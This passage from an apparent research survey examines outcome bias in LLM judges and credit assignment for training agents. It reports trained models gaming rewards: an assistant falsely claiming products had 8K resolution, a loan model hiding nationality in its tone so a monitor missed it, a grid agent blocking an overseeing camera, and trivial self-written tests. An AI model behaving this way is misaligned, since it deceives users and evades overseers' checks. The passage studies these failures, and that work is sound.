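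After the better tool had failed by chance, sessions given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Sessions given the same log with either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases each. A lucky success of the worse tool produced almost no comparable shift.

Some of the 11.6% may not be a mistake. In half of the tasks, according to the log, failures were independent, one-off events, so switching tools was clearly an error. The lesson's effect in these tasks was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the log did not include this information. Switching was not clearly an error there, because a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had developed a fault. The effect in those tasks was 18.1 points.

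Bad luck affected the next decision by up to 35 points in six of the eleven models (Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and by less than 10 points in the other five (three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). Part of the effect may come from the method, because ReasoningBank uses different instructions after a success and after a failure, and the failure instruction includes a request for recovery procedures. A judge with a neutral scoring prompt might react less. Still, the experiment shows that a chance result can change what several current models conclude from an agent's decision, even when they have the information to recognize the result as chance.

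### Does a correct answer hide faulty reasoning?

In mathematics, the outcome is the final answer, which a judge can usually see. If the judge takes a correct answer as evidence that the reasoning is sound, it will approve the same wrong steps that an outcome reward fails to penalize.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) included this problem, under the name fallacy oversight, in a set of tests for judges that compare two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with 500 mathematics and science questions. Each question had two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the clearer answer so that its reasoning no longer made sense but its result stayed correct. A judge that checks the reasoning should switch to the other answer after this change.

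Lukassen and colleagues focus on typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Most are language models with further training. For the typical model of the eight they tested, the probability of choosing the rewritten answer fell by 0.83. These models therefore mostly rejected the faulty reasoning even though the result was correct.

Spotting faulty reasoning is easier in this test than it would be in training, because the judge always sees a sound answer beside the faulty one. A judge that scores a single trajectory has nothing to compare it with. The test also doesn't measure how the result itself affects the score. That would require scoring the same faulty reasoning with both a correct and a wrong result, so that any difference could be attributed to the result.

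### How easily does a stated verdict change a judge's mind?

Other experiments give a judge information about the work that should not affect its score. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters which of two summaries was better. In most of the tests, both summaries had the same content and were paraphrases by the same language model. The judges first saw false labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive program. They then judged the same summaries again with the labels swapped, and between 76% and 85% of the verdicts changed.

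This is only an analogy for step scoring, because the labels identify a source rather than a result. The rate is also high partly because the summaries were nearly identical, which made any preference arbitrary, and the judges almost never declared a tie when they saw no labels. A verdict based on a real difference in quality should be harder to overturn.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests judges that evaluate agents and can use tools to examine the environment. In one case, an agent had moved a database to a new system, and two judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false report from an earlier screening that the run had failed. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. The first judge followed a false claim about the outcome over evidence it had collected itself. This verdict was on a whole run, but a judge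 with the same tendency would have even less evidence against a false claim when scoring steps, since it can seldom check a step's contribution in the environment.

### What does leakage do to training?

Suppose a judge scores a step by adding its quality (0 or 1) to twice the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A bad step in a successful attempt scores 0 + 2 = 2, while a good step in a failed attempt scores 1 + 0 = 1, so training on these scores would favor the bad step. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* describes the corresponding mistake in veterinary medicine, where people credit a treatment for an animal's recovery without considering that the animal might have recovered anyway.

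Averaging over many attempts reduces the damage when both steps are options in the same situation. If the good step leads to success 60% of the time and the bad one 50%, their average scores are 2.2 and 1.0, so the good step still ranks higher. In a single comparison, the bad step scores higher whenever it succeeds and the good one fails, which happens in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of cases. In this case, leakage makes training noisier, so training needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

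Averaging does not help if the steps come from different tasks. In an easy task that the policy solves 90% of the time whatever it does at this step, a bad step scores 1.8 on average. In a hard task that it solves 10% of the time, a good step scores only 1.2. A process reward model trained on both could learn to recognize easy tasks instead of good steps. GRPO avoids most of this error because it compares attempts at the same task.

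It might seem safer to have the judge ignore results and excuse bad luck, but that can mislead training as well. Suppose action A succeeds 80% of the time and action B 50%. Scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure gives A an average of 0.80 and B an average of 0.50, so the ranking is correct. Now suppose the judge thinks B looked prudent and gives its failures 0.7. B's average becomes

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$$

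and the worse action ranks first. Any score above 0.6 for B's failures would be enough to reverse the order.

The error comes from treating the two actions differently. If the judge gave every failure the same score x, an action with success rate p would average

$$p + (1-p)\,x = x + p\,(1-x)$$

This still rises with p as long as x is below 1. With x = 0.7 for both actions, A would average 0.94 and B 0.85. A judge that scores failures leniently only when they look careful replaces information about what works with its own assessment. Outcome bias is a mistake when rating a single decision whose chances are known, but a training algorithm learns the chances from the results of many attempts.

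### What if the judge remembers the outcome?

Removing the end of a transcript does not help if the judge learned the outcome in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a company's loan announcement. The training data can contain both the announcement and later articles about the rise in the share price, so the model learns the two together. When someone asks for a forecast based on the announcement alone, the model may recall the rise rather than infer it from the announcement.

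Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured this in 15 models with 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy. Each snapshot contains only figures that were public at the time. The model proposes eight hypotheses about what markets will do, each with a direction. Jia then compares how often it forecasts a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those around the 2008 crash, and in 36 calm ones. The difference is the gap. Each snapshot comes in four versions:

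- **Full:** the date and the accompanying context are visible.
- **Date only:** the model sees the date, but other clues to the period are gone.
- **Masked:** the date is gone as well.
- **Wrong date:** the figures are real, but the date is 66 months off.

The effect of the date is

$$\text{date effect} = \text{gap}_{\text{date only}} - \text{gap}_{\text{masked}}$$

The economic figures are the same in both versions, so a positive effect comes from what the model associates with the period. All six models from 2026 showed a clear effect, as did four of the five from 2025 and none of the three from 2024 with a usable measurement. Size does not explain the difference, since two Qwen models from successive generations both use about 3 billion parameters at a time, yet the date effect was 23.7 percentage points for the newer one and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the older.

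When the months were given false dates, several models' forecasts followed the dates instead of the figures. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones. Other clues can matter as much as the date. For GPT-5.4-mini, context accounted for more than half of the 33.8 points that the date and context together added to the gap. Masking hides the clues that trigger the model's knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge, so Jia treats measurements from masked data as lower bounds.

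The models in this study made forecasts and did not judge steps. A judge could have the same problem when it scores an agent that trades in a replay of 2008, or one that repairs a well-known software bug whose fix was in the judge's training data. Using tasks that date from after the judge's training ended avoids this, but the safe period starts at different times for different models. Jia could determine the last month for which a model recalled market outcomes in 12 models, and that month varied by 22 months among them.

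### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the result. In Jhang's study, this lowered two models' estimates by 3.93 and 0.85 points, but there was little or no hindsight bias to correct. Nakayashiki added three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons, asking the model to consider whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. The share of sessions that chose the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the model received the same neutral instruction after successes and failures and could recommend no change. Neither version reliably reduced the harm in every affected model. The second prompt no longer treated a failure as something to fix, and its larger effect suggests that a judge's prompt should not vary with the result.

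Warnings were even less effective against an irrelevant earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a random score below 4, presented as the rating of a previous attempt. Seven models gave lower ratings when they saw this score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it accepted dropped by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect. A final result could be even harder to disregard because, unlike a random score, it may be relevant.

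Another approach is to have the judge record its observations before it learns the result. Tapwal and colleagues had their judges write notes on each summary with quotations as evidence, locked the notes, and let the judges use only these for scores and a verdict. Changing the labels then changed 5% to 22% of the verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the earlier procedure. Some of this improvement probably came from the judges declaring most of the near-identical pairs equal under the new procedure, which left fewer preferences for the labels to reverse.

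Stronger evidence comes from agents that respond to criticism. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), agents recorded their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence before reading a user's reply. The user then complained about work that was correct. On one set of software patches, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave in to 28.4% of the complaints without a record and to none with one. For the stronger Gemini 4.0 Argon, the rate fell from 8.9% to zero. Writing the same record after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit, so when the agent writes the record matters more than the extra reasoning. Telling agents to stand firm worked badly because they also rejected valid criticism.

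This method would be easy to adapt to scoring steps, although it involved a complaint rather than a task outcome, and agents who were defending their own work. A judge could score each step using only the steps up to that point, and software could store the scores before showing the judge the ending. To revise a score, the judge would then have to cite something specific in the later steps. Every step would also have a score from before the ending was shown and one from after, which direct tests of leakage need to compare.

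Hiding the outcome from the scorer is the most reliable way to keep it from distorting the scores of earlier steps. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model to ignore information and preventing it from seeing it. One way to do the second is to ask a fresh copy of the model that has never received the information. Many process reward models are designed not to see the outcome. The scorer in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, has no access to later steps. Outcomes still enter the training labels, but as success rates over several continuations, so a single lucky or unlucky ending has less influence.

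Prompted judges can also work from a partial record. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads an agent's record up to a certain step and estimates the probability that the attempt will fail within the next three steps. According to its instructions, it sees no future steps. To keep the outcome hidden, the rest of the input must also omit clues such as a file name that contains the result or the attempt's total number of steps.

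Hiding the ending also hides evidence that a fair score may need, such as whether the agent ever used the results of a search.

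## When does knowing the outcome help to assign credit?

The result of an attempt is also evidence about its steps. If attempts that include an action succeed more often than attempts that start from the same situation without it, the action probably helps. A judge that never learns any results cannot discover this. It is hard to decide how much a result should change the credit for an action, but a formula gives the exact answer if the relevant probabilities are known.

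### The hindsight formula

The usual way to estimate an action's credit is to ask what return it leads to. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, asked the reverse: given the return, how likely is it that the agent had taken this action? Call this probability h(a|s,z), for action *a*, situation *s* and return *z*. By Bayes' rule,

$$h(a \mid s,z) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(z \mid s,a)}{P(z \mid s)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,z)} = \frac{P(z \mid s)}{P(z \mid s,a)}$$

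P(z|s) is the chance of the return z if the policy acts as usual, and P(z|s,a) is the chance if it starts with action *a*. If the action makes the return more likely, h is larger than π, so the ratio π/h is below 1. If the action makes no difference, the ratio is 1.

The next step is to multiply this ratio by the return and average over trajectories that start with *a*. The probability P(z|s,a) cancels out:

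$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi}{h}\,Z \;\middle|\; s,a\right] = \sum_z P(z \mid s,a)\,\frac{P(z \mid s)}{P(z \mid s,a)}\,z = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\,z = V(s)$$

Over the same trajectories, the return alone averages Q(s,a). Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,Z)}\right)Z \;\middle|\; s,a\right]$$

Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. A succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%, so the policy succeeds 65% of the time. The return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

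| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action, given a success (h) | 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.615 | 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.385 |
| Credit after a success, 1 − π/h | +0.1875 | −0.30 |
| Credit after a failure | 0 | 0 |
| Average credit | 0.8 × 0.1875 = +0.15 | 0.5 × (−0.30) = −0.15 |
| Direct calculation, Q − V | 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15 | 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15 |

The formula gives B negative credit when it succeeds, because success is more likely after A. A judge with outcome bias would praise B for the same success. The formula also never penalizes A for bad luck, since a return of 0 produces zero credit. It uses the outcome only to compare the action with what the policy would otherwise have done.

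The formula requires h to be above zero for every return the policy can obtain. The step north in the key-and-door puzzle violates this condition because no attempt that includes it can succeed. Its true advantage is −0.59, but the formula would give it 0. The policy would still learn to avoid the step, but only indirectly, because credit for the useful action makes the wrong one less likely.

In practice h is unknown, so Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second network alongside the policy to predict the action from the situation and the return. In a small problem with two actions and noisy, overlapping rewards, this beat a standard policy gradient. In another problem, the first choice determined the last reward and random rewards came in between. There the method did no better than the standard one, because the network had to model the noise. A variant that used later states instead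 of the return did better.

Larger problems proved harder. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov et al., 2021) listed learning h from limited data as an open question. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes that early in training, a policy's actions may carry little information about the return, which leaves little to learn h from.

### Asking the policy to score itself

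A language model might supply h without this extra training, because it can already predict a good deal about which actions lead to which results. It can also assign a probability to existing text, which takes much less time than writing new text.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, built a method called HCAPO on this idea. After a successful attempt, they add the final state to the prompt for each earlier step. The policy then reports how probable it finds the action it took, averaged over the action's tokens so that long actions are not at a disadvantage. Call this hindsight score pₜᴴ. The theory calls for the ratio h/π, but Tan and colleagues consider π intractable for free-form text and divide by the average hindsight score of the attempt instead:

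$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p_t^{H}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} p_k^{H}},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)$$

Clipping keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. HCAPO multiplies the attempt's discounted return by this weight, normalizes the result across the group and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it sets negative corrections to zero, so a step can lose credit only relative to other steps.

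Seven months later, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) objected in *RELACE* that, without a denominator, an action can get a high hindsight score simply because it was the obvious thing to do, with or without knowledge of the outcome. RELACE scores each action twice, once with the original prompt and once with the outcome added, and divides the second score by the first. It then divides this ratio by its average over the attempt and clips the result to the same range.

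The table illustrates the difference using an invented attempt with two actions. It leaves out HCAPO's temperature setting, which shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps their order.

| | Probability without the outcome | Probability with the outcome | Ratio | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious action | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Decisive action | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

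HCAPO gives more credit to the obvious action, although the outcome provides no information about it. RELACE gives more credit to the decisive action, but it also lowers the credit of the obvious one. The obvious action has a ratio of 1, which should leave its credit unchanged, but RELACE averages over the attempt, so each action's weight is relative to the rest of the attempt. According to *TreeHCA* (2026), when the reward is yes or no, the exact ratio ranks actions by their success rates, but only among actions available in the same situation. This ranking therefore doesn't extend to the steps of one attempt, which come from different situations.

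RELACE partly makes up for this by comparing each action's weighted return with those of actions taken from a matching state in other attempts. This comparison comes from GiGPO, an earlier method that doesn't use hindsight scores. GraphGPO, another of the methods tested, merges the attempts into a graph of states and gives credit for progress through it.

Both studies trained small Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved.

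| Method | Figures from | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | Tan and colleagues | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
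| GraphGPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 92.7 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| RELACE | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

HCAPO improved on GRPO by 7.7 to 14.2 points, but on GiGPO by only 0.3 to 3.5. Comparing actions taken in the same state, as GiGPO does, therefore gives most of the gain without asking a language model about hindsight. The baselines are also uncertain, because both studies took them from earlier papers. GRPO's score on WebShop with the smaller model differs by more than 14 points between the two sets of figures, which is more than HCAPO gained there. With the newer figures, GRPO beats HCAPO on WebShop at both model sizes.

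RELACE's lead may also come partly from its discounting. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.6 per step, compared with 0.95 for the GiGPO baseline. Five steps before the end, a success is worth 0.08 with RELACE's factor and 0.77 with GiGPO's, so RELACE puts much more weight on finishing quickly. In a test on WebShop with the smaller model, weighting returns by hindsight scores without the denominator reached 75.8%, and the full method reached 79.4%. The 3.6-point difference supports the criticism of HCAPO, but only weakly, because the full method's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

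Even a perfect h would not make either method exact. The identity behind them, Q = 𝔼[(h/π)Z], averages over all attempts from a situation, whichever action they started with. HCAPO and RELACE apply the ratio only to the action the attempt took, so the action's success rate counts twice. In the example with A and B, the ratios are 1.23 and 0.77, so the averages are 0.98 and 0.38 instead of 0.80 and 0.50. These averages are in the right order. The difference between them is twice what it should be, though the clipping limits this effect.

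The estimates of h also have faults. Tan and colleagues noticed that the policy readily scored the action that cleaned an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the object or opening the cupboard it was in. They averaged each step's value with that of the next step, which passed some credit back to the earlier step. This raised the larger model's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, but barely helped the smaller one. Averaging also gives credit to a useless step that comes just before a useful one.

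RELACE's hindsight prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the final observation. If the task was to cool a potato and put it on the table, and the final observation mentions only a potato on the table, the new prompt gives no reason to value the trip to the fridge. Chakrabarti and Indurthi therefore describe their weights as measuring relevance in retrospect rather than causal contribution.

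Hindsight scoring took only about 8% of the training time in both studies, since the model just had to process existing text.

### Turning written advice into an advantage

HCAPO and RELACE give the policy the outcome and leave it to work out what follows. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) adds an intermediate step. In this method, RICL, a second language model reads everything that happened after a given step, including the rewards, and writes advice for that step. An example is to pick up the green key first instead of walking toward the grey box. The advice goes into the policy's prompt, and the change in the policy's action probabilities becomes the estimate of the advantage:

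$$\hat{A}(s,a) = \beta \cdot \operatorname{mean}_i\left[\,\log \pi'_i(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s) + c_i(s)\,\right]$$

π is the policy without advice, π′ᵢ is the policy with the advice from trajectory *i*, and β sets the scale. The mean runs over all the trajectories, and cᵢ(s) is the same for every action in the situation. The difference between the two logarithms is +0.69 if the advice doubles an action's probability and −0.69 if the advice halves it.

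The method comes with a theorem that, for any two policies, there is a reward function under which the logarithm of their ratio is proportional to an advantage. The theorem would therefore hold even if the advice were nonsense, but the reward function would then favor bad actions. Only an experiment can show whether the estimate matches the advantage for the actual task.

The first experiment uses a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right, where the true advantages can be calculated. RICL needed about 10 trajectories to estimate them as accurately as plain averaging of returns did with about 1,000. It needed fewer because of the language model's prior knowledge that keys open doors. That knowledge could produce a confident error in an environment with unfamiliar rules, such as the one where locks accept the wrong key.

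The researchers then used their method, RICOL, to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. GPT-4o mini wrote the advice. RICOL needed about a tenth as many steps in the environment as PPO with a language model of similar size, and about a fiftieth as many as PPO with a small network trained from scratch. The trained policy also outperformed GPT-4o mini, which on its own succeeded at most 40% of the time on any task, so the policy did more than copy GPT-4o mini. However, these step counts leave out the computation GPT-4o mini needs to write advice for every step of every trajectory.

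RICOL could still be trained when some of the advice was wrong. On one BabyAI task, the researchers replaced the adviser with statements that an action had been right or wrong, and flipped some at random. Training still worked when only 70% were correct. Random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but an adviser that makes the same mistake every time would keep pushing the policy in the wrong direction. The method needs a list of all possible actions in each situation, so it suits a grid world better than an agent that writes long text.

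### Knowing the answer instead of the result

An evaluator can also know the correct answer, whether or not the agent found it. On the short Who&When logs, judges that read the logs in portions located the faulty step more often when they had the correct answer. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the correct answer to score the searches of an agent that can search up to three times before it replies.

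Their method measures how much the retrieved documents help a model to produce the reference answer. A frozen copy of the policy receives the question and the set of documents found so far, D, and reports how probable it finds each token of the reference answer *y*, which is L tokens long:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log \pi(y_\ell \mid \text{question}, D, y_{<\ell})$$

The credit for search *k* is the rise in Φ from just before that search to the end of the attempt, divided by a constant of 6:

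$$U_k = \frac{\Phi(D_3)-\Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

Suppose Φ starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 when the second search returns misleading documents, and stays there after the third. The three searches receive +0.17, −0.50 and 0. The first search gets little credit for a large improvement because the second undid most of it. Its credit therefore resembles a value under the current policy more than an assessment of the search itself. The method then compares these credits with those from other attempts at the same question, and gives no positive credit to a search that returns only documents the agent has already seen.

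The frozen copy's input excludes the agent's reasoning and search queries. Otherwise, the policy could raise the probability of the right answer by mentioning likely candidates in its reasoning, even when its searches had found nothing. The agent has no access to the reference answer, because the method uses it only during training.

Unlike GRPO, this approach provides a signal even when all eight attempts in a group fail, because some may have found better evidence than others. In training with a 3-billion-parameter model, 97.8% of such groups produced some credit. The trained models had the following average accuracy on questions from seven datasets.

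| Training method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO, another method with outcome rewards only | 35.43% | 40.56% |
| GiGPO | 36.96% | 41.09% |
| Evidence-based credit | 38.22% | 42.62% |

Evidence-based credit beat GRPO by 1.03 points with the smaller model and 4.80 with the larger one. But GRPO did unusually badly with the larger model, and evidence-based credit led the best alternative there by only 1.53 points. The difference in behavior was clearer. The smaller model repeated a search query in 42.4% of attempts when trained with GRPO, compared with 24.8% when trained with evidence-based credit.

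Where the credit went mattered as much as how the method calculated it. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a variant of the method that limits the effect of each search, which scored 38.05% on the smaller model. When they gave the credit only to the words of the search query, and not to the reasoning before it, accuracy fell to 35.27%, below plain GRPO. Spreading the first search's credit over the whole attempt gave 36.42%, also below GRPO. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the same retrieval signal had different effects depending on how it entered the update, and that it worked best when it was applied to the search that had produced the evidence.

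An agent may need a document that doesn't immediately make the answer more probable. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, it first has to learn who directed the film, and the page that names the director may not mention a birthplace. *EG-GRPO* (2026) addresses this with a list of the facts needed to answer each question. A judge finds the earliest document that supports each fact, and the method credits the turn that retrieved it. The list comes from the program that generated the question, so the method doesn't transfer directly to questions that come without such a list.

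### Should the evaluator see the consequences?

All these methods assume that an evaluator gives better rewards when it knows more about the outcome. Two studies from January 2025 reached opposite conclusions about this assumption because they were designed to prevent different failures.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses feedback from evaluators who have to guess the consequences. For example, a customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation doesn't yet know whether the product is any good, so the rating depends on what the customer expects. The assistant can raise those expectations by making things up, and training on such ratings rewards it for doing so.

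The remedy is to show the evaluator the consequences before asking for a rating. In the main experiment, a simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. After the conversation, a large language model simulates the customer's purchase and whether the product meets the requirement, then rates the assistant. Utility is −1 for a product that lacks the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

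With ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. The trained assistant claimed that products had 8K resolution when none did. With ratings given after the simulated purchase, both satisfaction and utility rose, and the assistant admitted that no product qualified. A study with 200 people then compared the two trained assistants:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
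|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings barely differed between the two assistants. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of a purchase's outcome can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Inaccurate simulations would still produce inaccurate rewards. In this experiment, the simulator only had to determine whether a product had a listed feature, and the researchers acknowledge that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

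Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with agents that exploit a flawed reward over several steps, in ways an overseer might not recognize. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early step if it leads to high reward later, for whatever reason. Under their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), each step is trained only on its own reward:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a) \right]$$

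The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer can consider effects as far ahead as it likes, but it must make the forecast without seeing what the step led to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those that make sense to the overseer in advance.

They tested this in three environments designed to contain an exploit:

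- **Programming:** a language model writes tests for a task and then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
- **Loan applications:** a language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the rewritten text. The recorded correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With MONA, it did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
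- **A grid with a camera:** an agent should push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. An agent trained to plan far ahead blocked the camera with one block and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent did not.

In another version of the loan experiment, approval of the rewriting step depended on its outcome. A frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the result determined the step's reward. The exploit came back because the policy learned to convey nationality to the frozen model. Developers use much the same procedure when they label steps for a process reward model by sampling continuations, so the result applies to many of those models too.

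MONA gives up some performance because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate in advance, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. Poor forecasts by the overseer also cause problems. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval in the grid, the agent had to optimize over more steps to solve the task, but optimizing over too many brought back the exploit. They considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, and agents that take dozens of turns have far more opportunities for such exploits.

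*MONA* responds directly to *RLHS*. It argues that misleading a customer is a single-step exploit, which other methods of helping overseers could address without exposing training to the risks of hindsight. It acknowledges that MONA leaves this problem unsolved, because an agent can still gain approval by making a step look better than it is, as *RLHS* demonstrated. Neither study tested its method on the other's problem.

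### What makes the outcome informative

Both results follow from how well the recorded outcome matched what the designers wanted. In the shopping task, the simulated purchase was closer to the customer's interests than the immediate rating was. In the loan task, the recorded decisions rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers had forbidden. Better credit assignment would not have helped, because even an exact hindsight formula would correctly credit a clue to nationality for its effect on the recorded outcome. For example, if half of the summaries contain a hidden clue, and decisions are right 100% of the time with it and 70% without it, the average is 0.85 and the formula gives the clue an advantage of +0.15.

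The policy also shouldn't be able to influence the information about the outcome that the evaluator receives. In the shopping task, the assistant's claims could influence what the customer bought but not whether the product met the requirement. The evidence-based scorer never saw the search agent's reasoning. HCAPO and RELACE are more exposed to this influence because the policy scores its own actions and changes as it learns. In one RELACE run, the average hindsight score rose from 0.24 to 0.79 over 200 training steps. The actions may have become better suited to their outcomes, or the policy may have become more confident in the actions it usually takes. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

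How much a single result should change a judge's assessment of an action depends on the information the judge already has. If it has records of the success rates, as in the earlier example of two export tools, the result of one run adds nothing to an assessment of the choice. If it doesn't, the result is informative, but less so than it may seem. Suppose an unfamiliar action is equally likely to have a success rate of 80% or 50%. After one success, the probability that the rate is 80% rises from 50% to 62%, and after one failure it falls to 29%. Eight successes in ten attempts raise it from 50% to 87%, so results from many attempts can support a firmer score than the single transcript a judge usually reads.

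## What happens when a policy is trained on a model's step scores?

Step scores change a policy only through the advantage, so their effect depends on how the training method combines them with the outcome reward. A method can add a step credit to the outcome advantage. The hindsight methods HCAPO and RELACE instead multiply an attempt's return by a weight for each step. A method can also gate the step scores, using them in the update only under certain conditions, such as when every attempt at a task has failed.

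The table uses invented numbers to show the resulting advantages for two steps of the failed attempt at the key-and-door puzzle. The outcome advantage is −1 if other attempts in the group succeeded and 0 if all failed. The step credit is +1 for picking up the key and −1 for the step north. The additive method halves this credit, and the multiplicative method uses weights of 0.5 and 1.5.

| Group | Step | Added | Multiplied | Gated |
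|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some attempts succeeded | Picks up the key | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Some attempts succeeded | North | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| All attempts failed | Picks up the key | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| All attempts failed | North | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

When every attempt fails, the policy learns nothing from step weights because they multiply a learning signal of zero. Adding step credit provides a signal whether or not the attempts' outcomes differ, but it also lets the judge's errors into the update in both cases. The gate keeps those errors out when the outcomes already distinguish the attempts.

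### Sum or minimum?

In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It also had trouble judging whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels would not scale. It wrote that a learned process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers.

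Three months later, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the hacking to defining the return as the sum of the step scores. Ten steps scored 0.6 add up to 6, while three steps scored 0.9 add up to 2.7, so the policy gains by writing more steps of lower quality. Taking the minimum score instead gives 0.6 and 0.9, which ranks the three better steps higher. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that summing also lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for wrong ones.

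One recorded solution had three planning steps and six solving steps, some of which were wrong. Summing the rewards gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solving steps had negative returns, including two that the process reward model had scored at 0.90 and 0.70. A policy trained on such returns learns to plan without solving anything.

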